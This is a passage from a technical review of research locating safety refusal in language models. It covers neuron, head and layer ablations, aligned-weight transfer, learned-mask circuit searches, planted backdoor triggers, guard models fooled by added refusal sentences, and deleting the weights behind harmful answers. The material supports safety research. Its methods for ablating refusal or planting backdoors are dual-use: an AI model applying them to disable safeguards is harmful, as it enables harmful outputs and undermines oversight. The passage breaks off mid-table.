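| Qwen2.5 7B | 87 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78 | 8 |

Herring and colleagues say that refusal fell by over 50%, which is true of six models. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within one point on average, and the text remained free of repetition. For comparison, they steered the whole residual stream with a single direction. At full strength, this made most models' output repetitive, and in two Qwen models the keyword classifier counted the broken text as refusal, giving refusal rates of 98% and 100%.

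When a language model graded the replies for harmfulness with the StrongREJECT rubric, scores rose by an average of 31% in the Qwen models but only 6% in the Llama models. The Llama models apparently stopped using refusal language far more often than they started giving useful harmful answers. The team also reports no control with random neurons, although the MMLU result makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

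The same search in the base models also found neurons that separated harmful from harmless prompts, mostly in late layers. Amplifying or ablating them changed the content of the reply but didn't turn refusal on or off. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing structure into a refusal gate. Qwen2.5 72B, the largest base model, is a partial exception because it already refused 35.4% of the prompts and ablation cut this to 21.2%.

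"Existing structure" here means the same layers more than the same neurons. Among the top 200 neurons for refusal, the base and instruction-tuned versions shared 17 in Llama 3.2 1B and 28 in Qwen2.5 3B. Chance would give fewer than one, so pretraining influences the selection, but at least 86% of the neurons were different. Searches for neurons involved in naming capital cities and in subject–verb agreement led to the same late layers, so the concentration there isn't specific to refusal. This may be because the rule compares raw activations across the whole network, so layers with larger activations contribute more of the selected neurons.

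### Attention heads

Neuron searches ignore attention. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored each head in two chat models that share a base, Llama 2 7B chat and Vicuna 7B. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, for head $h$ on a harmful prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Ships}(x, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\,p(x;\theta)\,\big\|\,p(x;\theta \setminus h)\,\big)$$

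where $p(x;\theta)$ is the model's distribution over next tokens and $\theta \setminus h$ is the model with the head ablated. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The score doesn't register the direction of the change. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals all begin in much the same way, so a departure from the usual opening probably leads towards compliance, and they check this by measuring ASR.

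They ablated heads in two ways. The first makes a head attend equally to every earlier token, so it passes on an average of the prompt instead of the parts it normally weights most. The second shrinks the head's output to almost nothing. Ablating the top-scoring head for each prompt with the first method raised ASR from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama 2 and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna.

In those figures, the ablated head could differ from prompt to prompt. To find heads that matter across prompts, the team collected final-layer activations for a set of harmful prompts and extracted their main directions. They then ranked heads by how far ablating each one rotated those directions. A greedy procedure called Sahara builds a group by adding the head that causes the largest rotation, leaving it ablated and searching again. In Llama 2, ablating one head chosen for the whole dataset raised ASR by 0.58 on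 JailbreakBench and 0.63 on another set, and ablating three heads raised it by 0.68 and 0.72. Ablating larger groups raised ASR slightly less because the model began to write nonsense, which counts as a failed attack under this scoring.

The team also checked specificity by ablating all 1,024 heads one by one, and most had a negligible effect on ASR. Ablating the important heads barely changed accuracy on standard tasks. Ships ranks heads by the effect of removing them, while Wei and colleagues chose heads by classifier accuracy. This difference may explain why the Ships result is more striking.

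Zhou and colleagues put one head at about 0.006% of the parameters. That is roughly the size of one head's slice of the query matrix, the only part the equal-attention edit needs to change. A head's slices of all four attention matrices come to about 0.03%. Zhou and colleagues also claim to be three orders of magnitude more precise than earlier methods that modified about 5% of the parameters. However, their three-head group, at 0.018%, is about 280 times smaller than that 5%.

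A larger problem is that the result depends on the kind of ablation. When the team shrank head outputs to almost nothing, and chose heads by the effect of that edit, ASR across the dataset rose by 0.03 at most. The top ten heads under the two kinds of ablation barely overlapped. Zhou and colleagues infer that safety heads matter for extracting information from the prompt, and that redundancy may hide the effect of removing their output. Another possibility is that a head that averages the whole prompt still writes an unusual signal into the residual stream, and later layers may respond to it differently than to a near-zero output. The equal-attention result is therefore strong evidence that disturbing one head can break refusal, but weaker evidence that refusal needs what the head normally contributes.

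### Layers in the middle of the network

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, worked with whole layers in four chat models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini. They put every request into the same template, so that the last token was always identical and its vector started out the same for every prompt. Any later difference had to come from information that attention brought in. For each layer $k$, they compared the vectors $v^k$ at that token and averaged

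$$g_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\angle(v^k_{n}, v^k_{m}) - \angle(v^k_{n}, v^k_{n'})\right]$$

over 500 random draws, where $n$ and $n'$ are harmless prompts, $m$ is a malicious one and $\angle$ is the angle between two vectors. If $g_k$ is zero, the layer's output separates a malicious prompt from a harmless one no more than it separates two harmless ones.

In all four models, the gap was almost zero in the first few layers, widened quickly in the middle and then levelled off. The three base versions the researchers could examine showed no noticeable gap at any depth, so they attribute the safety layers to alignment. This result is compatible with the finding that base models already contain neurons that separate harmful from harmless prompts, because an average angle between whole vectors can hide a difference in a few hundred neurons.

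The gap shows only where information about harm is present, so the second stage of the search tests which layers affect the model's behaviour. Li, Yao and colleagues multiply the weights in a range of layers by a constant close to 1, which strengthens or weakens those layers' contribution. Multiplying layers 7 to 12 of Llama 3 by 1.2 cut the number of malicious prompts the model tended to answer from 29 to 9. Shifting the edges of the range changed such counts very little, so the team used a more sensitive measure, over-refusal, and chose the range where scaling affected it most.

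Six of Llama 3's 32 layers contain about 16% of its weights, a much larger share than any other method selects. Li, Su and colleagues later tried to identify safety layers in the same four models but couldn't reproduce the result.

### Copying weights from an aligned model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari copied selected weight matrices from a safety-trained model into an unaligned model with the same architecture. If the hybrid refuses requests that the unaligned model answered, the copied weights must be responsible, because nothing else changed.

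Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, the unaligned model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, and the aligned one is RealSafe-R1-7B, a version trained further on about 15,000 safety examples. In the Llama pair, the unaligned model is Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and the aligned one is a publicly released fine-tune called saferlhf_ultra_sft. They say this fine-tune started from the instruction-tuned variant of Llama. If the unaligned model is the plain pretrained one, the copied weights also include the effects of Meta's own post-training.

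From each of three benchmarks (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench) they kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered. The unaligned model therefore starts at 0 refusals and the aligned model at 30. They read all the replies themselves. These are the refusals out of 30 for the main hybrids:

| Pair | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
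| Qwen | all attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen | all MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Qwen | first half of layers | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen | second half of layers | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| Llama | all attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | all MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Llama | first half of layers | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama | second half of layers | 0 | 2 | 0 |

MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. But the comparison doesn't control for size. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLPs hold about four times as many weights as the attention blocks, so they should transfer more refusals even if refusal were spread evenly over all the weights. The best evidence that size isn't the whole explanation is that attention weights transferred no refusals in the Llama results on SGXSTest and AdvBench.

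The MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. The Qwen hybrid refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, selected in the same way, whereas the attention hybrid refused none. The Llama hybrid also refused none, but only five harmless prompts were available to test it.

The team next divided the MLPs into blocks of four consecutive layers. Starting from the unaligned model, they tried each block, kept the one that produced the most refusals, then tried each remaining block alongside it, and continued until every MLP was in place. This is a greedy search, meaning that earlier choices are never revised. In all six searches, the first choice was Block 3 (layers 8 to 11, counting from 0).

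This agreement is the paper's most striking result, but the individual margins were tiny. In the Qwen pair, Block 3 alone produced 7 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, compared with 6 and 9 for the next best block. In the Llama pair, it led by 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 on the same benchmarks. On SGXSTest, it tied with other blocks in both pairs, so the team ranked the tied blocks by their number of other safe answers. The replies also involved some random sampling. Block 3 would be very unlikely to come first in all six searches by luck if the searches were independent, but they covered only two pairs of models.

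The full searches make it harder to call refusal localised. The columns give the number of blocks copied so far, and the entries are refusals out of 30:

| Pair and benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | – |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 | – |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 | – |
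| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |

In five of the six searches, adding an aligned block reduced refusal at some point. Blocks can also reinforce each other just as strongly. In the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, copying the eight blocks one at a time produced a total of 3 refusals, while copying them together produced 21. The last block added, which the search had passed over seven times, raised the count from 12 to 21. Block 3 may be the best place to start, but in this pair copying it without the other blocks has almost no effect. Its four layers of MLP weights also make up about 9% of the model, so it isn't small.

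Zong and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiments with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, filtered by the same rule. The MLP hybrid refused 61 of the harmful prompts and the attention hybrid refused 8. Among single blocks, Block 3 again produced the most refusals, 13, compared with 11 for Block 6 (layers 20 to 23), and it refused only one harmless prompt. As the greedy search added blocks, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. Refusals of harmless prompts rose throughout, from 1 to 33. The second half of the network also produced more refusals than the first half, 44 compared with 24, even though Block 3 is in the first half.

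The larger sample confirms the advantage of MLPs and the interactions between blocks, but the evidence for concentration in layers 8 to 11 remains modest. Zong and colleagues caution that their experiments show where safety-relevant information is stored, not how the model computes a refusal.

### What transfer and ablation can establish

The results for attention look contradictory. Copying all the aligned attention weights transfers little refusal, yet disturbing a single head can break it. A small change to the earlier toy network shows how both can happen. Add a neuron E that detects harmful requests, and suppose that pretraining already created it. A and B each read E's output and can trigger refusal on their own, and only safety training created them. The two tests then give these results:

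| Component | Copied into the base network | Ablated in the aligned network |
|---|---|---|
| E | no refusal, since the base already has E | refusal fails |
| A | refusal appears | refusal survives through B |
| B | refusal appears | refusal survives through A |
| A and B | refusal appears | refusal fails |

Copying tests whether the weights that safety training changed can transfer refusal. Ablation tests whether the aligned model still refuses without a component, regardless of whether that component came from safety training or pretraining. E fails the transfer test and passes the ablation test, while A does the reverse.

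E may have counterparts among attention heads. Zhou and colleagues replaced the aligned model's attention weights with those of its base model, and the model stayed almost as safe. The important heads also overlapped heavily between Llama 2 chat and Vicuna, which had different fine-tuning but the same pretraining. Safety training may therefore have left these heads mostly unchanged and taught the MLPs to act on the information the heads supply.

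The same distinction helps explain why the neuron counts differ so much. Chen and colleagues needed about 20,000 neurons to make an unaligned model safe, whereas Herring and colleagues disrupted refusal with a few hundred in a model of similar size. Losing one part can be enough to break a mechanism, but restoring it requires every part the unaligned model lacks.

A successful transfer doesn't show that Block 3 is sufficient in the strict sense, because the rest of the base model is still running and may contribute much of the refusal behaviour. It also doesn't show that Block 3 is necessary. Zong and colleagues didn't put the unaligned versions of layers 8 to 11 into the aligned models, so we don't know whether those models would stop refusing without Block 3's safety training.

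## The case for a self-sufficient refusal circuit: learning the selection by optimisation

Most searches for safety components score each component on its own or add components to a group one by one. Two papers with Miao Yu as first author, *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and the later *SafeEvo* (Yu and colleagues, October 2026), argue that the components found this way may not work together. Both papers use optimisation to choose all the components at once, looking for a set that can refuse on its own while the other candidates are off. *SafeEvo* adds that component scores usually describe the choice of a single token, whereas a refusal is a whole reply.

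Earlier work also required a circuit to work alone. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) retested circuits that other researchers had found by activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. When they set everything outside a circuit to zero, the circuit often performed close to chance, and the rest of the model still did the task adequately when they removed the circuit instead. They argue that zeroing is the fairer test because patched values leave traces of the original input in the network, which makes a circuit look better than it is. Critics reply that zeroing puts the model in states it never normally reaches.

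DiscoGP learns which weights and connections to keep in a circuit. Its loss is lower when the circuit gives the same answers as the full model, the rest of the model performs at chance, and the circuit is small. *SafeSeek* and *SafeEvo* apply similar ideas to safety.

### Switches that gradient descent can set

Both safety papers attach a switch to every candidate unit. Behind each switch is a learnable number $q$, which determines a soft value $\tilde m$ between 0 and 1 and a hard value $m$:

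$$\tilde m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q}}, \qquad m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tilde m > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model multiplies the unit's output by $m$, so the unit is fully on when $q$ is positive and fully off otherwise. Training adjusts only the $q$ values and leaves the model's weights frozen.

A hard switch gives gradient descent nothing to work with. Changing $q$ from 0.20 to 0.19 leaves $m$ at 1 and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator solves this by replacing $m$ with

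$$\tilde m + \mathrm{sg}(m - \tilde m)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as constant. The value of this expression is $m$, but its slope is the slope of $\tilde m$. At $q = 0.2$, for example, the soft value is 0.55, the unit is on, and the slope is about 0.25. If the loss would fall with a little less of the unit's output, the update lowers $q$, and the unit goes off once $q$ reaches zero.

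A purely soft mask would make this trick unnecessary, but the search could then end with many units at, say, 30% strength. Rounding them to on or off would change the model's behaviour.

When every switch is on, the gradient for a row's switch is the sum of each weight in that row times its gradient. SNIP uses the same products but discards their signs. Learned switches gain an advantage only after some of them are off, because the gradients are then computed on a network without those units, so the search can detect units that compensate for each other.

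### SafeSeek's backdoor circuits

*SafeSeek* allows four sizes of unit: single weights, rows, attention heads and whole layers. (It calls a row a neuron.) Its general objective is

$$\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{masked}}(y \mid x)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_u \tilde m_u$$

The first term keeps the masked model's output close to the full model's on a chosen dataset, and the second penalises every unit $u$ that stays on. For its two case studies, the team learned a pair of masks, one for a small circuit and one for a large remainder, and penalised units that appeared in both masks. Each search used 100 examples and took about half an hour.

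The first case study concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that someone trains into a model and that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. They are a convenient test because the researchers know that fine-tuning put them there. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained a trigger. One backdoor made the models refuse harmless questions that began with a nonsense phrase. Another produced harmful answers, and a third made the models misclassify news stories rewritten as poetry. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that set off the planted behaviour.

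In Llama, switching off 0.42% of the rows cut the success rate of the refusal backdoor from 100% to 0% on familiar prompts and to 0.4% on a different dataset. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 72.5% to 72.0%, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. The poetry backdoor was harder to remove and still succeeded on 15.2% of familiar prompts and 30.1% of new ones.

The team also ran the refusal backdoor's circuit alone. With 1.7% of Llama's rows or 6.8% of Qwen's, it gave the planted refusal to every triggered prompt and to almost no clean ones. The clean prompts make this a useful test because a circuit that refused everything would fail it. However, the circuit only had to avoid the planted refusal on those prompts and didn't have to answer them well.

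*SafeSeek* describes the backdoor circuits as structurally orthogonal to normal abilities, but its figures suggest the opposite. The backdoor circuit and the clean remainder share 1.70% of Llama's rows and 6.75% of Qwen's, which is nearly the whole circuit in both models. So the 0.42% of rows whose removal ends the backdoor in Llama must be mostly different from the 1.7% that reproduce it on their own. The cleaned model still contains nearly all of the isolated circuit but no longer has the backdoor, so a set of rows can produce a behaviour in isolation and fail to produce it when the rest of the model is running.

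### SafeSeek's safety circuits

The second case study used attention heads and MLP rows as its units. Removing 3.03% of the heads (31 of 1,024) and 0.79% of the MLP rows raised Llama's attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9% on LLM-LAT, the set of harmful requests that supplied the search data. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks for AI agents, the rate rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The team says the edit preserved 92.1% of general capabilities, which matches the fall in the MLP-edited Llama's MMLU score from 69.7% to 64.2%. That drop is about an eighth of the model's margin over guessing.

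The experiment has no control with random units, so some of the rise could come from general damage. Another search, over rows alone, raised ASR to 96.1% and 96.6% on the two datasets by removing 0.32% of the rows. Removing heads alone was less effective. With 8.89% of the heads removed, ASR reached about 60% on both datasets and MMLU fell by 10.4 points.

The isolated safety circuit again differs from the set the team removed. It has about three attention heads and 1.38% of the MLP rows, so at least 27 of the 31 removed heads are not in it. In Qwen, the isolated circuit has 9.1% of the MLP rows, which is hard to call extremely sparse.

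*SafeSeek* presents the Llama circuit as sufficient for safety because its ASR was 0 on both datasets. This is weak evidence of refusal, since a model with three working heads may be unable to write coherent text, and a judge would label nonsense as safe. The paper recognises this problem in another experiment, where backdoor masks were learned without the straight-through estimator. The backdoor's success rate fell to 0, but so did accuracy on GSM8K, and the paper attributes the low success rate to model collapse. It doesn't report how often the isolated safety circuit refused.

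Learned masks can still find useful targets for an edit. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) adapted these masks to guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts and replies. They found that adding a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to a harmful reply could make a guard label it harmless. Suppressing a few heads and neurons cut the average rate of such failures in seven guards from 16.39% to 3.44% and barely changed the guards' ability to recognise real refusals. The edit also worked on another dataset and with the sentence in positions the search had not covered.

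### SafeEvo's three-part loss

*SafeEvo* searches for refusal circuits in base models, follows them through safety training and then tries confining that training to the circuit. The search can switch off individual rows of the gate, up and down matrices, but attention always stays on. Llama 3 8B has 1,048,576 of these rows, which the paper also calls neurons.

The circuit $C$ consists of the rows whose switches are on. The remainder $\bar C$ is the same model with every switch reversed. The loss is

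$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(C) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}(\bar C) + \lambda \sum_{\ell,p} \frac{1}{d_p} \sum_{i=1}^{d_p} \tilde m_{\ell,p,i}$$

The first term is small when the circuit gives a high probability to a written refusal. The second is small when the remainder gives a high probability to a harmful answer to the same request. The third adds up the average soft value in each matrix, where $\ell$ is the layer, $p$ is the type of matrix and $d_p$ is its number of rows. The team set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.05, and trained on 100 harmful prompts from LLM-LAT, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer.

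The earlier tiny MLP shows what each term does. Its gate matrix turned the input into the list (2, 3, 3). Suppose that $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, that the up matrix produces (1, 2, 1), and that the down matrix has one row for a refusal score and one for a compliance score:

$$W_{\text{down}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With all eight rows on, the products of the gate and up values are (2, 6, 3). The refusal score is 6 + 3 = 9 and the compliance score is 4 + 3 = 7, so the network refuses.

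Call the gate rows g1 to g3, the up rows u1 to u3 and the down rows d1 and d2. Now run only g2, u2 and d1. The gate list becomes (0, 3, 0), the up list (0, 2, 0) and the products (0, 6, 0). Row d1 turns these into a refusal score of 6, and the compliance score is 0 because d2 is off. The remainder has the other five rows. Its products are (2, 0, 3), and with d1 off its scores are 0 for refusal and 7 for compliance. The selection therefore passes both tests. Other selections fail in different ways:

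| Rows in the circuit | Circuit's scores (refuse, comply) | Remainder's scores (refuse, comply) | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| all eight | 9, 7 | 0, 0 | the remainder can't comply |
| g2 | 0, 0 | 3, 7 | the circuit can't refuse |
| g2, u2, d1, g1 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 | g1 adds nothing to refusal |
| g2, u2, d1 | 6, 0 | 0, 7 | none |

The row g2 on its own shows why a removal test isn't enough. The MLP multiplies each gate value by the matching up value, so removing either row sets the neuron's output to zero, but a circuit needs both rows to use the neuron. Without the refusal term, the search could return a set of rows that lack their matching gate or up rows. Removing that set would end refusal, even though the set would do nothing in isolation.

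Without the compliance term, the size term would still discourage keeping all eight rows, but it wouldn't make the search include backup paths. In the earlier four-neuron network, neuron A is enough to produce a refusal, but the remainder still refuses through B. Only the compliance term penalises selecting only A. It doesn't make the search include every backup. In the tiny MLP, the third neuron also feeds the refusal score, but the best selection leaves it out because its contribution disappears from the remainder once d1 is off.

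### From trained switches to a final circuit

*SafeEvo*'s main text describes switches that start at large positive values and a circuit made up of the rows still on when training ends. The appendix describes a different procedure, in which every $q$ started at 0.2 and training stopped after 50 updates. The team then kept the rows with the highest $q$ values: 10,376 in Llama, 9,972 in Qwen and 7,677 in Mistral. The lowest value they kept was about 0.5 in each model. Any row with a positive $q$ was on during training, so the optimiser was probably working with a larger circuit than the one the team tested.

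Such a short run also weakens the claim that the method selects rows jointly. The optimiser moves each $q$ by roughly 0.01 per update, so it would need about 20 updates to turn off the first switch. Until then, the refusal gradients come from an intact network, as they do when rows are scored one at a time. The compliance term gives no gradient during this phase, because the remainder starts with every MLP row off and turning on any single row still leaves the MLP's output at zero, as with g2 above.

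By this estimate, up to two-fifths of the search's updates do something close to gradient scoring. That doesn't invalidate the results, because the team tested the final circuits directly. But *SafeEvo* doesn't compare its circuits with same-sized sets chosen by a simple score, so it's unclear how much the joint search contributed to the isolation and removal results.

### The circuit on its own

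To test sufficiency, the team ran each circuit with the remaining MLP rows off and gave it harmful prompts from BeaverTails, which the search hadn't used. The table gives refusal rates in per cent:

| Model | Circuit's share of weights | Intact model | Circuit alone | Remainder alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 48.04 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 35.15 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 | 15.63 | 100 | 0 |

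These measurements are better than *SafeSeek*'s because they count explicit refusals, so a model that wrote nonsense would score 0. But the sample was only 50 prompts, and a result of 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as low as 93%. The intact models' rates also don't fit a sample of 50, because they aren't all multiples of 2%. The appendix gives Mistral's rate as 8 out of 50, or 16%.

Yu and colleagues report no test of the isolated circuits on harmless prompts, which is a more serious gap. They measure over-refusal only in complete models, before and after further training. The search data also contain no harmless prompts. A circuit that replied "I can't help with that" to every input would satisfy the refusal term and score 100% on BeaverTails.

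The results give some reason to suspect this. Intact Mistral refused 8 of the 50 prompts, while its circuit refused all 50. A circuit that reproduced Mistral's decisions would have refused only the same 8. DiscoGP's loss and *SafeSeek*'s general objective both reward matching the full model, but *SafeEvo*'s loss rewards refusing every time. The circuit may therefore contain the rows that help produce a refusal without the rows that determine when to refuse.

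The isolated circuit is also much larger than its density suggests, because the attention blocks and vocabulary matrices, which hold about 30% of the weights in Llama 3 8B, are still running. If attention heads recognise harmful requests, as the head-ablation experiments suggest, they could supply that information to almost any set of rows that can produce a refusal. The team didn't isolate a random set of rows for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the circuit's contribution from attention's.

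### Removing the circuit from the whole model

The removal test used 159 HarmBench prompts and did include a random control. The control set had the same number of rows as the circuit in every matrix. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit removed | Random rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | refusal | 55.35 | 0.00 | 37.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | ASR | 48.43 | 91.19 | 49.06 |
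| Qwen2.5 7B | refusal | 61.01 | 0.63 | 22.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASR | 32.70 | 88.68 | 64.15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | refusal | 35.85 | 0.63 | 42.14 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | ASR | 42.14 | 88.05 | 35.22 |

The evidence of specificity is clearest in Llama. Removing the circuit eliminated refusal and nearly doubled ASR, whereas removing random rows added only one successful attack. Random removal still cut Llama's refusal rate by 18 points, so the base model's refusals were somewhat fragile. Random removal made Mistral slightly safer.

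The Qwen result is much weaker. Removing random rows raised ASR by 31 points, more than half of the 56-point rise that followed removal of the circuit. It also cut refusal from 61% to 23%. *SafeEvo* describes the increases under random ablation as much smaller, which doesn't fit this model well. The experiment used only one random set per model, so it can't show whether Qwen's was unusually damaging. Ten or twenty random sets would give a range to compare the circuit with.

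The measured rise in ASR may be too large. The team judged replies with Llama Guard 3, one of the guards that Feng and colleagues found can miss harmful content when a reply also contains refusal wording. If an intact model refused and then helped anyway, the guard might have labelled the reply safe. Removing the circuit removes the refusal wording, so measured ASR could rise even if the harmful content stayed the same. Such mixed replies do seem to occur, because intact Llama's refusal rate and ASR add up to 103.8%, so at least six of the 159 replies counted as both refusals and successful attacks. This effect probably explains only a small part of the 43-point rise.

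### Refusal in base models

*SafeEvo* claims more broadly that weak refusal circuits already exist before safety training. Researchers used to assume that base models don't refuse. Arditi and colleagues assumed this in 2024, although they found that base models already had the refusal direction and that harmful prompts activated it much more strongly than harmless ones. They suggested that safety training connects an existing representation to refusal.

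*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and 3% of harmless ones, while the matching chat models refused 90% and 3%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, erasing the refusal direction ended most of the base models' refusals, even when the direction came from the chat version. This suggests that chat training strengthened a mechanism the base models already had. In LLaMA 1 7B, erasing the direction made little difference, so refusal in that model may work differently.

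LLaMA 1 refused about half the harmful requests, although its web data came from before ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against the idea that base models refuse only because they imitate chatbots whose replies ended up in the training text. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and when the team artificially strengthened refusal, the model often said it didn't understand or couldn't help. One author suggested in the discussion under the post that such phrases are common on the internet. The same discussion gives a refusal rate of 13% for Pythia 12B, an older model with a public training set.

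Newer base models may have had some safety training through their pretraining data. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen2's developers added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) found even larger differences between recent base models. On 200 direct harmful requests, a Qwen model refused 97.5%, a Llama model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. The paper suggests safety-related pretraining data as a possible cause. A refusal circuit in a recent base model is therefore weak evidence that refusal emerges from ordinary text.

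*SafeEvo* has evidence from only two base models, although it refers to three. Its "pretrained-only" Mistral is Mistral 7B Instruct, which the team used because the base version didn't reliably follow the instruction format. The Qwen control was poor, so the evidence for a specific refusal circuit in a base model comes mainly from Llama 3 8B.

In Llama, the removal test is good evidence that refusal depends on the selected rows. It's less clear that the base model already used those rows together as a circuit. With a million switches to set, a search can assemble behaviour from parts that didn't previously work together, and learned masks can do this even in networks with random weights.

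Herring and colleagues' ablations in base models mostly left refusal unchanged. This may not contradict *SafeEvo*, because the two studies selected parameters differently. Herring and colleagues selected neurons that respond differently to harmful requests, while *SafeEvo* looked for rows that make refusal text likely. A base model could easily have rows that help it write "I cannot" without a dedicated mechanism that links those rows to harm.

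## The case that harmful answers have their own parameters

The searches described so far look for the weights behind refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, look for the weights that produce the harmful answer itself. They reason that jailbreaks, which manipulate a model into answering a request it would normally refuse, work because the model still has the ability to answer. A model without that ability would be of little use to an attacker even if its refusal failed, so these weights may be a better target for safety work. The team deletes weights to study models and doesn't propose deletion as a finished defence.

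Researchers report that a model's ability to give harmful answers depends on about 0.0005% of its parameters. When they applied Wei and colleagues' earlier method to refusal, they had to remove about 2,600 times as many.

### Keeping the sign of the score

The method, B-TAP, multiplies each weight by its gradient, as SNIP does, but doesn't take the absolute value:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

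Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, given the request. Setting the weight to zero changes this loss by about $-I$. If the score $I$ is negative, deleting the weight should make the harmful answer less likely, so the weight helps produce that answer. B-TAP keeps weights with positive scores, which make the harmful answer less likely.

Take four weights and two harmful answers, with invented numbers. The last column is the weight's score on ordinary tasks.

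| Weight | Value | Gradients on the two answers | Signed score | Unsigned score | Benign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.5 | −0.2, −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| $w_2$ | −0.4 | −0.3, −0.3 | +0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| $w_3$ | 1.0 | −0.2, +0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| $w_4$ | 0.8 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

B-TAP deletes only $w_1$. It keeps $w_2$ because that weight suppresses harmful answers, and $w_3$ because its effects cancel out. It also keeps $w_4$, which contributes more to harmful answers than any other weight, because ordinary tasks depend on it too. An unsigned score would have ranked $w_1$ last. It would also have mixed weights that promote harmful answers with weights that suppress them, so deleting the top-ranked weights could have made the model more harmful.

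To protect ordinary abilities, Orgad and colleagues use Wei and colleagues' set difference to exclude the top weights for benign tasks. They keep the absolute value in the benign ranking because a large effect in either direction could be important, and because they consider the sign noisier for benign tasks.

The harmful data were 412 AdvBench requests with answers from a copy of the same model whose refusal the team had disabled. The team used another 100 requests to choose the settings. The benign data were 412 examples from Alpaca. The scores worked much better on plain text than on text in the models' chat format, perhaps because chat formatting draws the search towards weights that process the formatting.

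In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the team started with the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers and excluded any in the top 0.07% for benign tasks. The starting share was 0.001% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.0007% in the 32-billion-parameter version. The team couldn't take an equal share of every row, as Wei and colleagues did, because 0.004% of a 4,096-weight row is less than one weight.

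### How much harmful ability the deletion removed

The main tests used 150 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a separate dataset, in five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. A StrongREJECT classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for willingness and for specific, relevant help, so a compliant but useless reply should score low.

Asking the question directly would mostly measure refusal, so the team tested the models under attack. A bypass attack gets past refusal at the time of the request. In a combined attack, the team also weakened refusal in the weights beforehand. The table gives scores on the 100 AdvBench requests, using the setting that reduced harm most while costing no more than 0.05 of accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions:

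| Model | Bypass, before | Bypass, after | Combined, before | Combined, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
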